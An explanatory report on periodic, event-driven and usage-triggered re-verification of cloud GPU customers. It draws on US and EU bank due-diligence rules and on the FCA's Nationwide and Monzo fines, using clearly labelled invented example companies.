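# Ongoing re-verification of cloud compute customers

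## What a signup check establishes and how it goes out of date

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what risk that customer poses. Banks developed these checks, which in banking are part of a wider duty called customer due diligence. Under that duty, a bank must identify its customers and the people who own any customer that is a company, understand what each customer wants the account for, and monitor the relationship for as long as it lasts.

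Companies that rent out AI chips usually check customers when they open an account. A signup-only check is one that the provider never repeats. Re-verification means repeating part of the check later, either on a fixed date or because something about the customer has changed.

This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents processing power, storage or networking over the internet and runs its own software on it, while the provider maintains the machines. For AI, the most relevant machines contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large models.

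### Why governments care who rents the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, out of concern that they would strengthen the Chinese military and aid human rights abuses. An engineer in China can get around the restrictions without smuggling by renting chips in a third country's data centre and logging in remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave this workaround as its reason for the new rule on remote access that it announced in November (BIS 2026).

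In a 2024 proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, BIS described foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and then move quickly to replacement servers, which makes them hard to track. Egan and Heim (2023) raised a public safety concern in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The most capable models generally need the most compute (computing power), so the firms that rent it out are well placed to notice who is building a model that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

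Each of these worries concerns a restricted user, meaning a person or company that the law or the provider's own terms bar from the compute in question. A seller has little control over a chip after the sale. As Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a cloud provider keeps the chip, meters its use and can cut the customer off at any time. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that even a thorough KYC check on a chip buyer works only as a screen before export and cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. A cloud provider can repeat its checks for as long as the customer rents from it.

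### Opening the account

Tarnbrook Imaging, an invented company, is a small British firm that makes software for reading X-rays. Its two founders each own 45 percent, and a university owns the other 10 percent.

In March one of the founders opens a cloud account. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that means entering an email address and password, choosing a personal or business account, and giving contact details, a payment method and a billing address. The customer then completes what AWS calls identity verification by entering a phone number and the code they receive. Both types of account can do the same things, and according to AWS they differ only in the information they require for billing.

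Other providers may ask for more or less. When BIS asked the industry in 2021, commenters said that US providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment.

At this stage the provider has good evidence that somebody controls an inbox, a phone and a valid card, but very little that Tarnbrook exists.

In June Tarnbrook asks for 1,024 GPUs for two years. Orders of that size have not usually gone through a web form; in 2023, by Heim and Egan's account, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A negotiation gives the provider an occasion to ask harder questions. Suppose that Tarnbrook's provider is a careful one and works through the list that Egan and Heim adapted from banking. It asks for:

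- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office and tax number
- the names of its directors and senior managers
- the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and of every beneficial owner
- the purpose of the compute, and details of anyone to whom Tarnbrook will sublet it

A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. BIS's 2024 proposal included anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests, or who holds less but has "substantial control". Both of Tarnbrook's founders qualify, but nobody qualifies through the university's 10 percent stake. Tarnbrook has no parent company in June. If it were a subsidiary, the provider would also want to know its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

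The provider now looks Tarnbrook up in the companies register and compares the founders' passports with the names it finds there. It also checks those names against sanctions lists and the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology. The checks turn up no problems. Many customers in related trades probably go through less than this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, chip exporters mostly collect documents and sometimes compare them with a local business register.

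After the signup check, the provider has good grounds to believe that the company is real, that the founders are who they say they are and own what they say they own, and that none of them was on a list on the day it checked. For the purpose, though, the provider has little choice but to rely on Tarnbrook's written statement that it will train and run models that read X-rays. Egan and Heim, who want providers to ask customers about their purpose, accept that the answer can be difficult to verify in practice.

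What the provider has, in short, is a file with a date on it.

### What changes while the file stays the same

In October the founders sell their 90 percent to a Singapore holding company owned by a manufacturer in Shenzhen, so Tarnbrook now has an ultimate parent headquartered in China. Tarnbrook's name, registration number, office, bank account and the people who log in have not changed. The provider's file still lists two British founders with 45 percent each, which was correct in June.

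The sale alone could move Tarnbrook from one legal category to another, because US export rules in force since November 2026 depend partly on where a cloud customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The user can change even when the owners don't. Tarnbrook needs only a third of its chips in most weeks but has committed to paying for all of them, so it sells access to the spare ones to another firm, whose engineers log in through Tarnbrook's account. Tarnbrook is now a reseller, meaning a customer that rents compute and supplies some or all of it to a third party. Reselling is not improper in itself, and some businesses do nothing else. But the provider checked only Tarnbrook, and whether anyone checked the other firm depends on Tarnbrook. In its 2024 proposal, BIS worried that foreign resellers might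 keep no record of who their customers are, which would leave investigators with nobody to ask. The user can also change without Tarnbrook's knowledge if someone steals a password.

A customer's purpose can also change while its owners and staff stay the same. Suppose the X-ray software sells badly. In January the founders decide to train a general-purpose language model, and they raise their order from 1,024 GPUs to 4,096. The statement they signed in June was honest and accurate, but it no longer describes their business.

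In all three cases, the file was accurate when the provider made it, but a file can also be wrong from the start. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose declared line of business would justify heavy use of compute. Such a company might present the same convincing documents at every check. Re-verification mainly addresses information that has gone out of date. How much it also helps with information that was false from the start depends on whether the later check uses any evidence the first one lacked.

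### What a provider sees in ordinary operation

A later check can often use information that wasn't available at signup, because the provider has been running the customer's machines since then. To bill the customer, the provider has to know which chips they used and for how many hours. Google tells its cloud customers that it also records authentication details, device identifiers, internet addresses and their messages to support staff.

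*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) has the fullest inventory of the records that cloud providers hold on their customers, based on conversations with providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones. It sorts the records partly by how easily a customer could falsify them. Names, billing addresses and login locations are less reliable because a customer can fake many of them. Billing records are the most reliable, since a customer would find it very hard or impossible to falsify what hardware it ordered or how many hours it used. Measurements such as power consumption and the traffic between machines, which providers already collect to keep the service running well, fall in between. A customer could reshape its work to disguise these, but the work would probably run more slowly.

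A provider can roughly estimate how much computing a customer has done from billing records alone. The estimate is the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times the peak operations per second of each chip, times the share of that peak they reached. Heim and Egan calculated that a very large training run of 10^26 operations would need at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak, to finish in 60 days. At the same rate, Tarnbrook's 4,096 chips (if they were H100s) would perform about 8.5 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. This total is the most that could have gone into training any single model, though the provider can't tell from the bill whether it all went into one model or into fifty small ones.

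Traffic patterns may further narrow down what the chips are being used for. During training, a large group of chips tends to exchange data at a high rate and send little to the outside world. A model serving the public sends a steady stream of small replies to many addresses, though traffic may drop at night.

A provider usually cannot inspect a customer's code, data or training run settings. This is by design, because customers would otherwise be unlikely to put their most valuable work on someone else's computers. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes such inspection technically impossible. Providers also don't ordinarily see their customers' own customers. The firm that buys Tarnbrook's spare chips appears in the provider's records, if at all, as a few more logins on Tarnbrook's account.

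*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that providers' existing data cover the core indicators that monitoring would need. The paper's serious caveat is that, although researchers have sorted workloads accurately when customers cooperate, nobody has systematically tested whether the sorting works when a customer deliberately disguises AI work as something else.

The provider can detect some of Tarnbrook's three changes more easily than others. The jump to 4,096 GPUs appears on the next invoice. The outside firm's engineers may show up as logins from an unfamiliar place, unless they hide their location. The sale of the company leaves no trace on the machines, so the provider has to check a share register or hear from someone who has.

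### Three ways of checking again

A periodic refresh repeats the checks on a fixed schedule, for example every one, three or five years. It is meant to catch unreported changes to the details in the paper file, such as new owners, a new director or a new office. On a yearly schedule, Tarnbrook's provider would check the companies register again the following June and find the holding company there.

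An event-driven review repeats the checks when a defined fact about the customer changes, such as its owners, address or sanctions status. This design is aimed most directly at a change of ownership. The provider must learn of the change, perhaps through a contract term that requires Tarnbrook to report a sale, or through a service that monitors company registers. The 2024 BIS proposal was partly event-driven, since any new beneficial owner added to an account would have gone through the same identification as the person who opened it.

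A usage-triggered review is prompted by the customer's behaviour on the service. It is meant to catch a change of purpose and, less directly, a change of user. Egan and Heim suggest that a review might be triggered when a customer buys more compute than its stated project should need, or when its usage looks like training after it had said it would only run a finished model. Tarnbrook's order for 4,096 chips would be an obvious trigger, and a run of logins from a country where it has no staff might be another.

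## US and EU rules on when banks must re-check customers

Banks were re-checking their customers long before anyone rented out AI chips, and their regulators have tried several rules about when to do it. US regulators are now dropping a rule that made banks ask about a company's owners every time the company opened another account, while the EU is about to limit how old the information in a customer's file may get. These laws do not cover cloud providers, but anyone who designs checks for cloud customers also has to decide what should prompt a new one.

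### The customary cycle of one, three and five years

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard on money laundering, which countries write into their own law. Its Recommendation 10 requires banks to continue due diligence for as long as they have the customer, and to match the amount of work to the risk. According to *Event-Driven KYC Monitoring vs Periodic Reviews* (2026), a guide by KYC360, which sells compliance software, FATF does not prescribe event-driven reviews. Banks and national regulators have to work out what "ongoing" means in practice.

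Many banks give each customer a risk rating, then review high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every three years and low-risk customers every five. A 2024 article on JD Supra, a site that carries articles by lawyers and consultants, calls this the traditional approach and adds that the depth of a review varies from bank to bank. A low-risk customer may get only a light or automated check.

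Scheduled reviews happen even if nobody notices a change in the customer, but they take a lot of labour. PwC estimates, as reported by KYC360, that reviewing a complex corporate customer takes up to 62 hours, against 105 minutes for a complex retail customer. The bank has to do this work whether or not anything has changed. Scheduled reviews can also catch changes very late. If the owners of a low-risk company sell it the month after a review, the bank's file may stay wrong for almost five years.

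### The US rule on new accounts

In 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that writes anti-money-laundering rules, issued the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which banks had to follow from 11 May 2018. Before then, US banks did not have to know who owned their corporate customers, and criminals and corrupt officials could use the financial system anonymously, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026).

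The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms. Each must identify anyone who meets the 25 percent threshold, as in BIS's 2024 proposal, and one person with significant responsibility for running the company, such as a chief executive. A company therefore has at most five beneficial owners under the rule, and at least one even if its shares are widely spread.

For each of these people, the bank must obtain a name, an address, a date of birth and a Social Security number, or another permitted identity number for a foreigner. The person who supplies these details must certify that they are accurate. The bank must then verify each named person's identity, but may do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. This verification checks whether the named people are who they claim to be, and is a weaker check on whether the customer named the right people.

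The rule required banks to do this for each new account. FinCEN had proposed limiting the duty to new accounts because many banks considered reviewing all their existing accounts extremely burdensome. It also thought that account opening was a fairly convenient time to get current information from a customer. But companies don't necessarily open accounts when their owners change. The requirement would apply three times to a company that opened three accounts in a week, but only once to a company that opened one account and kept it for twenty years.

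FinCEN relaxed the requirement in 2018. If a customer confirmed that the ownership information on file was still accurate, and the bank knew of nothing that cast doubt on it, the bank could record the confirmation instead of collecting a new form. The agency also exempted some routine renewals that technically created new accounts, including rolled-over certificates of deposit and loans renewed without new underwriting.

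The rule set no timetable for re-checking customers between account openings, but banks did have to keep customer information up to date "on a risk basis". FinCEN's April 2018 guidance explained that this duty arises when a bank learns, through its normal monitoring, of information relevant to the customer's risk, such as a possible change of beneficial owner. The US rules therefore already included an event-driven review, but it is triggered by the bank's discovery of a change, so a sale that the bank never hears about does not lead to a review.

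### The relief of February 2026 and the proposal to make it permanent

On 13 February 2026 FinCEN issued an order, numbered FIN-2026-R001, that ended the duty to repeat the ownership check at every new account. A bank now has to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners in only three circumstances:

- when the company first opens an account with that bank
- at any later time when the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call into question the ownership information it already has
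- as needed under the bank's own risk-based procedures for ongoing due diligence

Even when its own procedures call for a check, the bank may reuse the old information if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is accurate and up to date. The bank must keep a record of that confirmation. If the customer cannot confirm the information, or the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it, the bank must repeat the full identification and verification.

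Under the order, banks may still check owners at every new account, and they must still monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The law blog Financial Services Perspectives, in *FinCEN's New Exceptive Relief Order* (2026), warned banks not to treat the order as permission to scale back their wider compliance work.

FinCEN can revoke an order of this kind at its discretion, so banks that redesigned their procedures around it were taking some risk. On 17 November 2026 the agency proposed to write the relief into the rule, with the same three triggers. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

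The proposal would also tighten some customer checks. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number, and the rule would expressly confirm that they may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it. A change that matters more for re-checking would let banks obtain the ownership details from third parties, provided that the person opening the account certifies them, according to the investment newsletter article *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026). A bank that already buys company data could then fill in much of the form before contacting the customer.

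The third trigger matters most in this scheme, and what it requires depends on each bank's written procedures. A bank whose procedures call for a review of owners every one, three or five years must carry out those reviews, while another bank's procedures might rely almost wholly on alerts. Supervisors can object if the procedures do not fit the risk, but the ownership rule sets no review interval for them to cite. FinCEN's separate proposal of April 2026 on compliance programmes would not set one either, since Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports that it leaves the existing due diligence requirements unchanged.

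US banks are also less likely to learn from the government that a company has been sold. The administration has eliminated most of the beneficial ownership reporting that US law had required (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). A bank that wants to know who owns a private American company will mostly have to ask the company or pay a data supplier.

### Article 26 of the EU regulation

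The EU has put its rules for banks into a single law that applies directly in every member state, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, usually called the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. It entered into force in July 2024, and banks must comply from 10 July 2027. Article 26, *Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship*, covers re-checking.

Article 26 requires a bank to keep the customer's documents, data and information up to date. The time between updates must depend on the risk, and it may never exceed:

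- one year for higher-risk customers, meaning those to whom the regulation's enhanced due diligence measures apply
- five years for all other customers

These limits write the shortest and longest customary intervals into law. A bank can still re-check medium-risk customers every three years, but it cannot let any customer go longer than five, however harmless the customer seems. A draft EU technical standard for low-risk customers, which Springlex reproduces as *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations*, keeps the five-year limit even where the customer's circumstances have not changed, no event has called for an update and the bank has seen no unusual transactions.

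The bank must also review the customer's information, and update it where relevant, on any of three occasions between the scheduled updates:

- the customer's relevant circumstances change
- the law obliges the bank to contact the customer during that calendar year, either to review information about beneficial owners or to comply with EU rules on tax cooperation
- the bank becomes aware of a relevant fact about the customer

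The middle item saves work as much as it adds a safeguard, because a bank that already has to write to the customer can update the file at the same time.

Banks must check customers against sanctions lists more often than they update other customer information. Article 26 requires these checks regularly, at a frequency that matches the bank's exposure, and again whenever the authorities add a new name. This makes sense because a computer can compare a customer list with a sanctions list overnight, whereas working out who owns a chain of holding companies may take an analyst days. However, the sanctions checks partly depend on current ownership records, since a bank that still has last year's owner on file will screen the wrong name.

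The regulation required the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to issue guidelines on these requirements by 10 July 2026. AMLA missed that date. Its consultation on a draft ran until 3 September, and the final version is expected in the last quarter of the year, according to Vestlane (2026), which advises private funds on the rules. The guidelines can explain how banks should keep information current, but they cannot change the one-year and five-year limits.

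### One customer under each set of rules

Suppose Hollin Optics, a fictional lens maker, opens its first business account at a bank in January 2028. Its founder owns 70 percent of the shares. Eight months later, in September, she sells them all to an investor the bank has never heard of. In November, at month ten, Hollin opens a second account there. The table shows when the bank would have to check again under the original US rule, under the US relief (assuming it is still in force or FinCEN has made it permanent) and under the EU regulation.

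| | US rule as it stood from 2018 | US relief of February 2026 | EU regulation from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8, and the bank learns of the sale | Update the ownership information | Identify and verify the new owner | Review and update the file |
| Month 8, and the bank does not learn of it | No check | No check | A review is due, but the bank does not know it |
| Month 10, second account | Check the owners, or get the customer to confirm the old information | No check on account of the new account alone | No automatic repeat of the owner check, but due diligence must cover the new account |
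| Latest date for an update if nobody tells the bank | None until another account opens | None, apart from the bank's own procedures | Month 12 if higher-risk, month 60 otherwise |

If the bank learns of the sale in September, under all three rules it adds the new owner to its file soon afterward, and the second account makes little difference.

The rules lead to different results if Hollin doesn't tell the bank about the sale. Under the original US rule, the bank would have asked about the owners in November, two months after the sale. An honest company would then have named the investor, but a dishonest one could have said that nothing had changed, and the bank could have accepted that answer unless it knew of a reason to doubt it. The old trigger was therefore good at catching customers who had forgotten to report a change, but much less effective against those who wanted to hide one.

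With the relief in force, the bank no longer has to ask about ownership just because Hollin applies for a second account, so it can open the account and leave the founder's name on the file. If the staff handling the application notice a new signature or a new director, the bank would probably have facts that call the old information into question, and it would have to check again.

In the EU, too, Hollin's second account does not by itself require the bank to re-check Hollin's owners, but the sale does. Article 26 makes a change in the customer's circumstances a ground for review separate from the bank learning of a relevant fact, which arguably gives banks a reason to look for changes. A bank that finds none must still re-check Hollin by a deadline in January 2029 if it has classed Hollin as higher-risk, or in January 2033 if it has not.

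A US bank that follows the customary cycle would review Hollin on similar dates. It could lengthen or abandon the cycle if its supervisor accepted the reasons, but an EU bank could not go past the limit.

### Why the two approaches differ

The US change addresses a complaint that banks had made for years. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, told FinCEN in 2020 that some banks routinely open several accounts for one customer on the same day, and that reconfirming the owners each time was a burden with no apparent benefit. The Institute of International Bankers added in 2022 that large companies open accounts frequently, so the rule made staff spend time on customers the bank already knew well. WilmerHale likewise sees little value and much friction in collecting the same information again. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, argued more broadly that banks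 can use the time they save on duplicate checks to focus on customers who pose more risk (statement carried in Newsroom America's *Comptroller Gould Backs FinCEN Plan to Streamline Customer Due Diligence Rules*, 2026).

FinCEN's argument against repeating the ownership check is hard to dispute for accounts opened on the same day, but it weakens as the gap between accounts grows. A company that opened its last account three years ago may well have changed hands since. FinCEN could have limited the waiver to customers whose owners the bank had verified in, say, the previous twelve months. Instead, it waived the check for everyone and otherwise relied on each bank's own procedures. In the February order, FinCEN conceded that repeated checks may produce useful information but maintained that a blanket requirement fits poorly with a risk-based approach.

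There is little evidence on either side. Gayed cites FinCEN's estimate that about 5.46 million corporate accounts are opened each year, based on 14,554 institutions each opening 1.5 accounts per business day over 250 business days. FinCEN acknowledged that the figure of 1.5 rests on limited information. The total also includes first accounts, for which the check is still compulsory, so it is not a count of the checks that banks will save. FinCEN put no dollar value on the savings, partly because it lacked data on how often existing customers open further accounts. Its February order also gives no figure for how many changes of owner the repeated checks had revealed, which would be the most useful number to have.

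The case for a maximum interval is that ownership can change without the bank's involvement, and a deadline prompts a check whether or not the bank hears of the change. Didit, an identity-checking company, points out that shareholder registers go out of date while dates of birth don't, so the timing of repeat checks matters more for companies than for individuals. The bank often won't hear of a change. Vestlane gives the example of an investor in a private fund, whose relationship with the fund may last ten years, with long periods of no observable activity. Public registers can help, but JD Supra's article warns that they tend to be less reliable in less mature markets, where customers also tend to carry more risk. Alerts from registers may therefore fail for the customers about whom a bank most needs them.

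Fixed review limits lead to a large number of reviews that find nothing, and they give only modest protection for ordinary customers. If Hollin's bank waited until the five-year limit, the founder's name would stay on the file for 52 months after she sold. The one-year limit would cut this to four months, but only if the bank had already recognised Hollin as a higher risk. If the founder sold to a dangerous buyer and nobody told the bank, it might be missing the very fact that would have changed its rating.

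Cloud providers would have to adapt both models. A check at each new account would miss Tarnbrook's larger order, because the company can place it through its existing account. The nearest equivalent would be a check at each large new order. The EU's intervals are also long by the standards of AI development. On Heim and Egan's figures, a customer with enough chips could finish a very large training run in 60 days, so a provider that checked even its riskiest customers once a year could host six such runs in a row between checks.

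## The Nationwide fine and the evidence on continuous review in banks

Nationwide, the world's largest building society (a lender owned by its members), had about 18 million customers in 2021. It had written rules on how often to re-check them, but no system for doing so for a large share of them. On 11 December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, fined Nationwide £44,078,500 for failings between October 2016 and July 2021, after a 30 percent discount for settling early. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes one customer's case in enough detail to show roughly when different kinds of review could have caught a £27 million fraud.

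### Reviews that existed only on paper

From October 2018 Nationwide's policy was to review high-risk customers every two years, standard-risk customers every three and low-risk customers every five. In November 2019 it lengthened the interval for standard-risk customers to five years and planned to add event-driven reviews. By July 2021 it still did event-driven reviews only when a customer opened another account. Outside reviewers also found that it did no periodic reviews of existing customers below the high-risk tier.

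In October 2020 Nationwide rated just over 2,000 customers as high-risk, or about one in 9,000. It automatically rated people as standard risk unless they fell into a few narrow categories, such as having a charge or conviction for financial crime. After it improved its rating tool, it identified more than 18,000 others as potentially high-risk. A review schedule based on risk ratings does little good if the ratings are wrong, and Nationwide's ratings were unlikely to improve while nobody reviewed the files.

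Nationwide's records also show how slowly checks at account opening reach existing customers. In July 2019 it began asking for more information, but only from new customers and existing ones who applied for another product. In the year to March 2020 this covered 888,618 people, or 5 percent of its customers. At that rate it would have needed about twenty years to reach everyone, even if nobody applied twice. Nationwide did not use the new information in its risk scores until April 2021.

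Nationwide's transaction alerts might have made up for some of this, but they used the same thresholds for every personal customer outside the high-risk group. One man with a declared income of £37,500 received two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000 without setting off an alert. Nationwide later considered lowering the thresholds but decided against it, partly because staff would have had many more false alarms to investigate.

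### When a review could have caught Customer A

A customer the FCA calls Customer A opened a first account in April 2014, claiming to earn £80,000 a year and to own the home at the address given. The address contained the word "office". Over the next seven years, Customer A started more than 20 applications for accounts and cards and gave a series of addresses, none of them residential. One was linked to 59,666 companies.

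In March 2020 the UK government announced a furlough scheme to help employers pay staff who had no work because of the pandemic. Customer A made fraudulent claims under the scheme and had the money paid into a personal account that had previously received almost nothing from outside. About £100,000 had arrived by July 2020. The total reached £1.35 million over 13 months, and then £26.01 million arrived in eight days in 2021, nearly all of it in four payments of more than £6 million each.

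The table shows when different triggers would have prompted a review. The scheduled dates assume that Nationwide counted from April 2014, and the other dates come from the FCA's account.

| Trigger | When it would have fired | Furlough money received by then |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic refresh every five years | April 2019 | None |
| Periodic refresh every three years | April 2017 and April 2020 | None in 2017, at most about £100,000 in 2020 |
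| Application from an address with links to a fraud network | October 2019 | None |
| First furlough payment into a personal account | Spring 2020 | One payment |
| New application that matched the same network | July 2020 | About £100,000 |
| Same-day alert on any payment above £1 million | First of the four large payments, 2021 | Between £7 million and £10 million |
| Nationwide's actual monthly alert | Start of the month after the large payments | All £27.36 million |

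A periodic refresh in April 2019 could have found the office address and the nearly empty account, but not the fraud, which had not yet begun. If the reviewer had left the account open, the next five-year review would have been in April 2024, about three years too late. The October 2019 application was a better opportunity. Nationwide declined it along with two others from the same address that it had connected to a fraud network. The FCA thinks Nationwide's systems should have prompted a review of Customer A from about then.

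The usage trigger would have been simple to build. The furlough scheme was for employers with a payroll, and Nationwide offered no business current accounts, so a furlough grant paid into a personal account suggested that the customer was using it for business. By May 2020 Nationwide knew that about 5,000 personal accounts had received furlough or similar grant payments.

Better triggers might still not have stopped Customer A, because staff at Nationwide raised concerns three times and the follow-up was inadequate each time. In July 2020 the match with the fraud network led to an internal report, but the person who assessed it did not consider Customer A's other applications or transaction history and decided the activity was not suspicious. In December 2020 internal auditors noticed that Customer A had received more furlough money than any other customer, and in January 2021 Nationwide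 reported its suspicions to the authorities. It did not ask Customer A for more information or restrict the account. In March 2021 call-centre staff raised another report, but the team responsible did not pass it on because an internal rule exempted repeat reports within three months. The FCA found that the law allowed no such exception.

Nationwide then let Customer A open three savings accounts, one of them two days after the first very large payment. According to the FCA, no more furlough money could have reached Customer A's accounts if Nationwide had closed or restricted them in January.

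Nationwide's automatic system reviewed each month after it ended, and staff then had 20 working days to investigate. A separate rule sent payments above £1 million for manual review, but it did not cover BACS, the payment system through which the furlough money came. HMRC, the UK tax authority, found the fraud before the automatic alert appeared. HMRC recovered £26.54 million, and £820,687 is still missing.

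### Personal accounts that became business accounts

Nationwide had known for years that customers were switching personal accounts to business use, which its terms banned, and Customer A was an extreme case. In 2016 its internal auditors reported about 2,700 personal accounts that customers were clearly using for business. Each received at least 40 payments a month, while the average customer received four. Nationwide chose to tolerate this while it planned a business account, but it dropped that plan in 2020.

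In 2021 Nationwide tested a model that searched for signs of business use and flagged 133,200 customers. Nationwide eventually confirmed business use in about 16,000 accounts, or roughly one for every eight customers flagged, and closed nearly all of them. This ratio is one of the few published figures for what a search based on customers' behaviour finds, although the FCA does not report how many of the flagged customers Nationwide investigated.

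### Monzo's growth outran its checks

Monzo, an app-based bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The FCA fined it £21,091,300 in July 2025. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), before August 2020 Monzo had no process for reviewing existing customers' records. For most of that time it did not verify addresses either, and some customers gave Buckingham Palace as theirs. The FCA barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers from August 2020, but by June 2022 the bank had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restrictions.

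In August 2018, Monzo checked a random sample of 69,685 existing customers against the database of Cifas, a service through which more than 250 organisations share reports of suspected fraud. About 6,100 of them (8.72 percent) matched, a rate Cifas considered high. Monzo did not start screening new customers against the database until July 2020.

A match means that another organisation has flagged the person, which is far from proof of a crime. The test also does not show how many customers had changed since they joined, because Monzo had not checked the database when they signed up. The test does suggest that a later check can find a great deal if it uses evidence the first one lacked, even when the customer has not changed.

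### What banks have measured

Perpetual KYC is the industry's name for systems that monitor customers continuously and review them when something changes. It is meant to provide the event-driven reviews that Nationwide lacked. Little public evidence shows how well it works, and most of that evidence comes from companies that sell it.

*Always-On Compliance* (Romeo, 2025) quotes Ivar Lammers, who oversees financial crime prevention for wholesale banking at the Dutch bank ING, praising perpetual KYC and a test environment that the consultancy Capgemini had built for the bank, but the quote includes no results. Encompass (2025), which sells KYC software, reports limited progress in 2023, when cost pressures held back major investment, and some momentum from 2024.

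No bank appears to have published figures, such as costs, missed changes or false alarms, from before and after switching from scheduled reviews to perpetual KYC. There also seems to be no regulator's review, audit or academic study comparing the two.

A specialist interviewed by GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, said banks are unlikely to give up scheduled reviews completely. She cited old computer systems, the cost of replacing them and the fear of missing a real threat. Don Johnson of the consultancy EY told Romeo that global banks cannot rely entirely on triggers, because some countries require scheduled reviews and reliable sources of triggers are not widespread. He also called the current scheduled reviews of institutional clients "not particularly effective".

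Many people in the industry share that low opinion. In PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024*, 41 percent of 396 financial institutions in 40 countries named periodic review as their weakest control against money laundering. PwC considered this view largely misguided, because the other controls depend on knowing the customer. The survey collected opinions, and periodic reviews may find little because banks carry them out badly.

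The share of scheduled reviews that find no material change would be a more useful number, but nobody seems to have published it. An executive at Fenergo, another software vendor, told the trade publication A-Team Insight that genuine changes in the main risk factors are "minimal", but gave no figure. Banks presumably don't know the share either, since EY advises them to work out how many reviews are productive (leading to a material update, a new risk rating or more reports of suspicious activity) and how many are merely administrative.

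The number affects whether perpetual KYC saves any money. A bank that reviews each customer every five years does 0.2 reviews per customer per year. If a full review costs the same whatever prompts it, an event-driven system saves money only if its triggers lead to fewer than 0.2 full reviews per customer per year and the saving exceeds the cost of the software and data. Quantifind's *pKYC Convergence Summary Report* (2025), which draws on speakers from several data and consulting firms, warns that poorly chosen triggers can create more work than they remove. It gives a new address as an example of a change that does not merit a full review. That is sensible for most customers, but Customer A's addresses were among the best clues Nationwide had.

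### Where the 40 percent saving comes from

Several vendors claim, citing PwC, that perpetual KYC can cut the cost of keeping customer files current by up to 40 percent. *Perpetual KYC (pKYC)*, a blog post by the identity-check vendor iDenfy, attributes the figure to PwC's "Financial Crime Report 2024". *Client Lifecyle Management* (2026), a blog post by the banking software company nCino, gives the same figure and a similar report title, and links to what appears from the address to be a PwC services page. Neither post names a bank, a sample or a method.

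The claim has also become stronger as others repeated it. iDenfy wrote that organisations "can reduce" their costs by up to 40 percent. Unique's *Why Periodic KYC Reviews Are Costing Wealth Managers More Than They Realize* cites iDenfy but says PwC found that banks had cut their costs by as much as 40 percent.

A PwC report with the title that iDenfy gives is hard to find. PwC published its EMEA survey in April 2024, but neither iDenfy nor nCino mentions it. Unless the original report is found, the 40 percent figure comes only from companies that sell the product and has no published method behind it.

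*Perpetual KYC*, a page from PwC's Singapore office, gives a larger estimate. It says a medium-sized bank could save 60 to 80 percent, or about $14.4 million a year on corporate customers and $13.2 million on retail customers. The page advertises PwC's help with the switch and does not show how it reached these figures. They may be reasonable estimates of how much manual work software could replace, but they don't measure what any bank saved.

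### From alerts to reports

If a bank's staff still suspect a crime after investigating an alert, the bank must send a suspicious-activity report to the authorities (in the UK, the National Crime Agency). PwC's separate report on the UK respondents to its survey describes high volumes of false alarms and backlogs of alerts, without giving a rate.

In February 2018, Nationwide calculated that customers who used personal accounts for business accounted for 10 percent of all its alerts and internal reports of suspicion. Many of these went no further, but about 2,147 reports reached the National Crime Agency. The FCA doesn't give the total number of alerts or the number of reports that investigators used, so we can't calculate what share of alerts led to reports or what share of reports were used.

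Customer A's case also shows that a report may not lead to quick action. Nationwide alerted the authorities in January 2021, and by March it knew that HMRC was interested in the account. HMRC still paid Customer A another £26 million after that.

### What carries over to cloud providers

Banks have a legal duty to keep customer information current, and a regulator can inspect their files and fine them. Nationwide had that duty and a written policy, and the FCA warned it in 2015 about its "narrow event triggers", yet it let reviews lapse for years. A cloud provider that only promised to re-check its customers, with no outside inspection, might well do worse.

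Cloud providers also lack much of the evidence that banks can draw on. They can use the same sanctions lists and company registers, but they have no well-established equivalent of Cifas. If one provider closes an account because a restricted user was behind it, other providers may never find out. Banks can also test their alert rules on decades of confirmed money laundering cases. There are few confirmed cases of restricted users renting AI chips, so a cloud provider would find it harder to tell whether a trigger worked.

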